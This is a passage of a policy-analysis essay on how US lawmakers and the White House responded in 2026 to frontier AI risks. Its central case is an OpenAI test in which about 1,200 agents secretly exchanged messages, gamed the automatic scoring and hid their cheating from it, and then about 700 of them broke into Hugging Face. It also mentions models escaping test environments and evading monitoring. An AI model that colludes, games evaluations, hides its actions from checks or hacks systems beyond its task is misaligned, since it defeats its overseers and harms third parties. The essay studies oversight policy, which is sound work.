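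The sixth of their seven requests went well beyond cyber security. The members asked for a process to notice when a model suddenly became much better at hacking, at helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at AI research, including developing its own successors. They argued that agencies must be able to recognise such abilities quickly "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". This sensibly avoids the argument over timing, because the process would be useful even to people who disagree about how soon such abilities will emerge.

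Thirty-five members, more than half of them Republicans, signed a letter warning about AI that does AI research four months before Coxon made the issue famous. They worried mainly that a model that could build its successor would be more valuable to a thief and would leave the government less time to prepare. The emergencies they listed were stolen models, unauthorised users, foreign copies and releases without safeguards. In each of these the danger comes from people, and the members did not mention a model that escapes by itself. Staff probably wrote most of the letter, so it is weaker evidence of any one signer's views than a good question at a hearing would be.

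Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which counted 32 signers when it first reported the letter from members of Congress, found that the White House was already considering action. Disagreements over how strict to be and Trump's upcoming trip to China had delayed officials. The letter may have added pressure, but the order Trump signed 20 days later can't be attributed to it. The order included several of the members' requests, such as early access for trusted defenders. But it gave the leading roles to Treasury and the NSA instead of CISA and CAISI, as the members had wanted, and its tests did not cover weapons or AI research.

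The executive branch soon went further on misuse than Congress had asked. When the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, members of Congress were sceptical and cautious, and some told CyberScoop they needed more information. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit its next model to government-approved users. Based on the spring and early summer alone, the White House appeared to take frontier AI more seriously than Congress did.

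### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began helping one another cheat. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. The best public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

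Cyber security officials and people worried about loss of control can reasonably describe this incident in different ways. The officials would see an intruder who got into a company's computers through flaws in its software. They would advise the company to repair the flaws, change its passwords and watch its network more closely, which is good advice whether the intruder is a person or a machine. People worried about loss of control would focus on the fact that nobody had told the agents to break in. Repairing Hugging Face's computers would leave the agents just as likely to break into another company that had something useful to them.

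OpenAI accepted both descriptions. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security and traced the agents' behaviour back to May. Some of METR's evidence is reassuring. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though they tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program. But they had worked together for days on something their makers did not want, and they could do real damage without any ill will towards humans.

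Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was going on. Officials could not have known then either, unless Hugging Face told them. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also said that summer that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

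The first responses from the executive branch were brief. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, testified to the House Science Committee the day after OpenAI's announcement. On July 23 a White House official told Reuters that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). Combs (2026) reported the same day, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI would not comment. Neither the White House statement nor the FBI's refusal to comment shows how officials classified the event.

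Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, gave a clearer response. He used the break-in to address suppliers who are slow to repair flaws, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*. He treated the break-in as a cyber security problem because his job required it, which doesn't mean he had no opinion about who or what was responsible.

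In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after the announcement, and Lieu said the government needed authority to "shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Representative Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). They had drafted the bill before the news broke, so its timing reflects their preparation more than their reaction.

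Other members asked for information. By August 11, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents got out, and they wanted hearings (Stanciuc (2026), *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Democratic senators who complained that month about the controls on Anthropic called July "a dramatic example" of the risks and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*). In the same letter, they warned that secret, case-by-case restrictions could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable (Office of Senator Warner (2026)). They wanted the government to act, but under rules companies could read beforehand. By September 10, senators of both parties were questioning OpenAI.

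Reports of Trump's first reaction differ. On July 30 Semafor wrote that he had raised the possibility of further controls. The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls* quotes him telling reporters in the Oval Office that week, with Nvidia's chief executive in the room, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here." He may well have said things that support both accounts. The White House seems to have seriously addressed the incident only in the September accord, whose signers agreed to try to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways".

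That phrase describes a failure of control in cybersecurity terms, roughly as the administration came to do. On the day of the accord, Cairncross urged company heads to watch how AI agents behave inside critical infrastructure (Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). This sound advice suggests he knew that an agent might do something its owner had not asked for. Two days later, he warned against too much regulation and pointed to China (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

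No federal agency published an investigation comparable to METR's, and none was clearly responsible for conducting one. Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. The final version of the White House's testing framework had no process for public reports either (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from September). METR's investigators could look only at what OpenAI agreed to show them. Their inquiry covered July 7 to 13 and excluded the company's safeguards and the full extent of the damage. The NSA or CAISI may have learned more in private, but the public and most of Congress had to rely on METR's inquiry, whose limits OpenAI had agreed to.

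### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, spending the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his shares when he left. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Drawing on the summer's events, he told WPLG that future systems with far greater abilities and the same "independent volition" could cause extreme havoc.

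Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that people who believed this kept building AI because they had commercial incentives and thought less responsible developers would get there first if they stopped. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

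Coxon and his colleagues revealed the beliefs of some informed people, not new test results, and other informed people disagree with them. In the 2026 survey of national security practitioners, a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The Anthropic researchers know far more than those practitioners about how the models work, but they may have joined the company because they already held their views on the risk. A legislator could reasonably be worried by Hubinger's number without adopting it.

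Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender. Greg Casar called the situation an emergency and wanted hearings and a ban on superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Moran preferred "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

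Congressional leaders did not change their calendar. The House had four working days left before a six-week election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill about data centres. Common Dreams quotes the head of a policy group saying the Senate committee in charge of technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

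eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP story, quotes Johnson's reason for refusing an emergency session: "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet the heads of the AI companies instead. A meeting would have cost little, and those executives had just asked for a slower pace, so members might have heard something that surprised them. Trump posted the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

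Democratic leaders used more urgent language but were also cautious. Hakeem Jeffries promised to make AI a priority, though he had not decided whether to back the select committee. A week after researchers had warned of extinction, Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Of these subjects, only testing has much to do with the risk of a model that nobody can stop.

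### What Young, Cantwell and Rounds thought was missing

On September 24 Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, asking for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber security experts. Young wanted officials to better understand the threat of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure (Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

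Discussions between the NSC and the companies used to be routine, and an NSC with a full technology staff would not have needed a senator to suggest them. In making the request, Young was also politely telling his own party's White House that it did not know enough. He raised the danger the White House was most likely to accept. That may have been tactical, since in 2024 he had backed a proposal to study the risks of artificial general intelligence.

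Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described the problem more broadly when they wrote on October 13 to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, who had just taken charge of the White House task force. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their claim that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, got round safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken "other unexpected actions". That last category could include many trivial incidents, but the senators were still describing a failure of control, and they wanted the government to test for it. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, a report for CyberScoop, also mentions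 their call for tests of whether models evade a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers try them out.

Cantwell and Rounds thought the White House lacked standards, independent testing and a properly funded CAISI with enough experts. They asked for lasting capacity, whereas the administration had mostly relied on meetings and agreements with companies.

Five weeks later the senators wrote to Clayton again, this time almost entirely about cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use, and governments and companies had taken sites offline to repair them. Banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent them. The senators also cited a test in which a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without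 permission, but added that this did not prove bad intent.

The flaws in PHP were a good reason for the change of emphasis, because defenders had to deal with them immediately. But the bank example shows how easily a question about control can turn into one about security. A bank needs to keep an unknown agent out of its accounts, and it can do this without learning whether the agent was sent by a thief, a customer, or nobody.

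### Which explanations survive

These responses might have differed because of what people understood, what the law let them do, party loyalty, the election, company lobbying or secrecy. Several of these probably contributed, but the three events provide stronger evidence for some than for others.

Legal powers explain much of how quickly each responded, but very little of what they chose to do. Bessent could call in the banks within hours, while the most that 35 House members could do quickly was write to Cairncross. The lack of any law on AI incidents also helps to explain why no agency took charge in July. In September, however, Trump and Johnson both had the authority to do more, since Trump had all the powers he had used in June and Johnson controlled what the House voted on. The June export controls would have been poorly suited to dealing with the agents that attacked Hugging Face,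 because the controls restricted foreign users and most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not released, but Trump could still have supported a bill.

Secrecy is a poor general explanation for the disagreements between Congress and the executive branch. The gap in evidence was widest over Mythos, which the NSA could test and most members of Congress could not, yet the two branches agreed on the danger. They disagreed most over Coxon's posts, which everyone could read. Secret test results might have made officials calmer than members in September, but nobody in the White House gave that as a reason.

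Secrecy does explain why so many letters from Congress consist of questions. By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House can influence what CAISI's testers find, Congress will have more trouble judging the evidence from the next event than it had with these three events.

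Lobbying mattered in May, when Trump delayed his order after objections from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, even though OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026)). But in September, when Amodei, Altman and Musk all said they wanted a slower pace, Trump and Johnson moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that the White House does not simply follow the leading AI companies. Lobbying remains a partial explanation, because executives may say something different in private, and chip makers and investors have their own interests.

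The election explains the timing of Congress's response better than the arguments members made. Coxon spoke eight weeks before the vote, when members wanted to be at home campaigning. Democrats could also expect to write a stronger bill after winning, and several talked about 2027. But Republicans would have had reason to support some limits if popularity had been their main concern, because more than half of Americans in a September poll said slowing AI development would be good. Concern in Congress also continued after the campaign. Cantwell and Rounds sent their second letter two weeks after the vote, and in December Adam Schiff announced his bill to require approval before release.

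Party loyalty and understanding of the risk are the hardest explanations to separate. Loyalty could explain the change in Republican support between May and September. Republicans could sign the May letter without contradicting Trump, who had not yet chosen a policy. By September he was openly dismissing the danger, and only a handful of them joined the calls for action. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) fits this pattern, since Jim Banks praised the administration's handling of Mythos while asking it for more. All 51 House members who wrote to the companies in August were Democrats, which also fits.

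A difference in understanding could also explain the same record. The May letter was about hackers, thieves and weapons, which nearly every politician can picture, while Coxon was talking about machines that nobody could stop. A Republican might have signed the letter and ignored Coxon because only the letter made sense to him. If so, the two parties would have divided in September whatever Trump thought.

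Loyalty can't explain why Moran, a Republican, helped to write the kill switch bill, or why Luna publicly disagreed with her own Speaker. It also can't explain why the senior Democrat, who had no loyalty to Trump, told Axios that Coxon was wrong. Young had taken artificial general intelligence seriously in 2024 but wrote to Rubio only about attacks on infrastructure, so differences in understanding can't explain that letter.

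The response to Mythos can't settle the question, because almost everyone moved in the same direction. The break-in at Hugging Face is more informative, since it was a real failure of control and happened before Trump called such dangers a hoax. Republicans responded to it less than Democrats did, which is weak evidence that loyalty to Trump's later position doesn't explain the difference between the parties, though Republicans may have been reluctant to embarrass an administration that favoured light regulation. A better test would be an incident that frightened Trump himself. If Republicans who kept quiet in September then called for limits on development, loyalty would look like the main reason for their silence.
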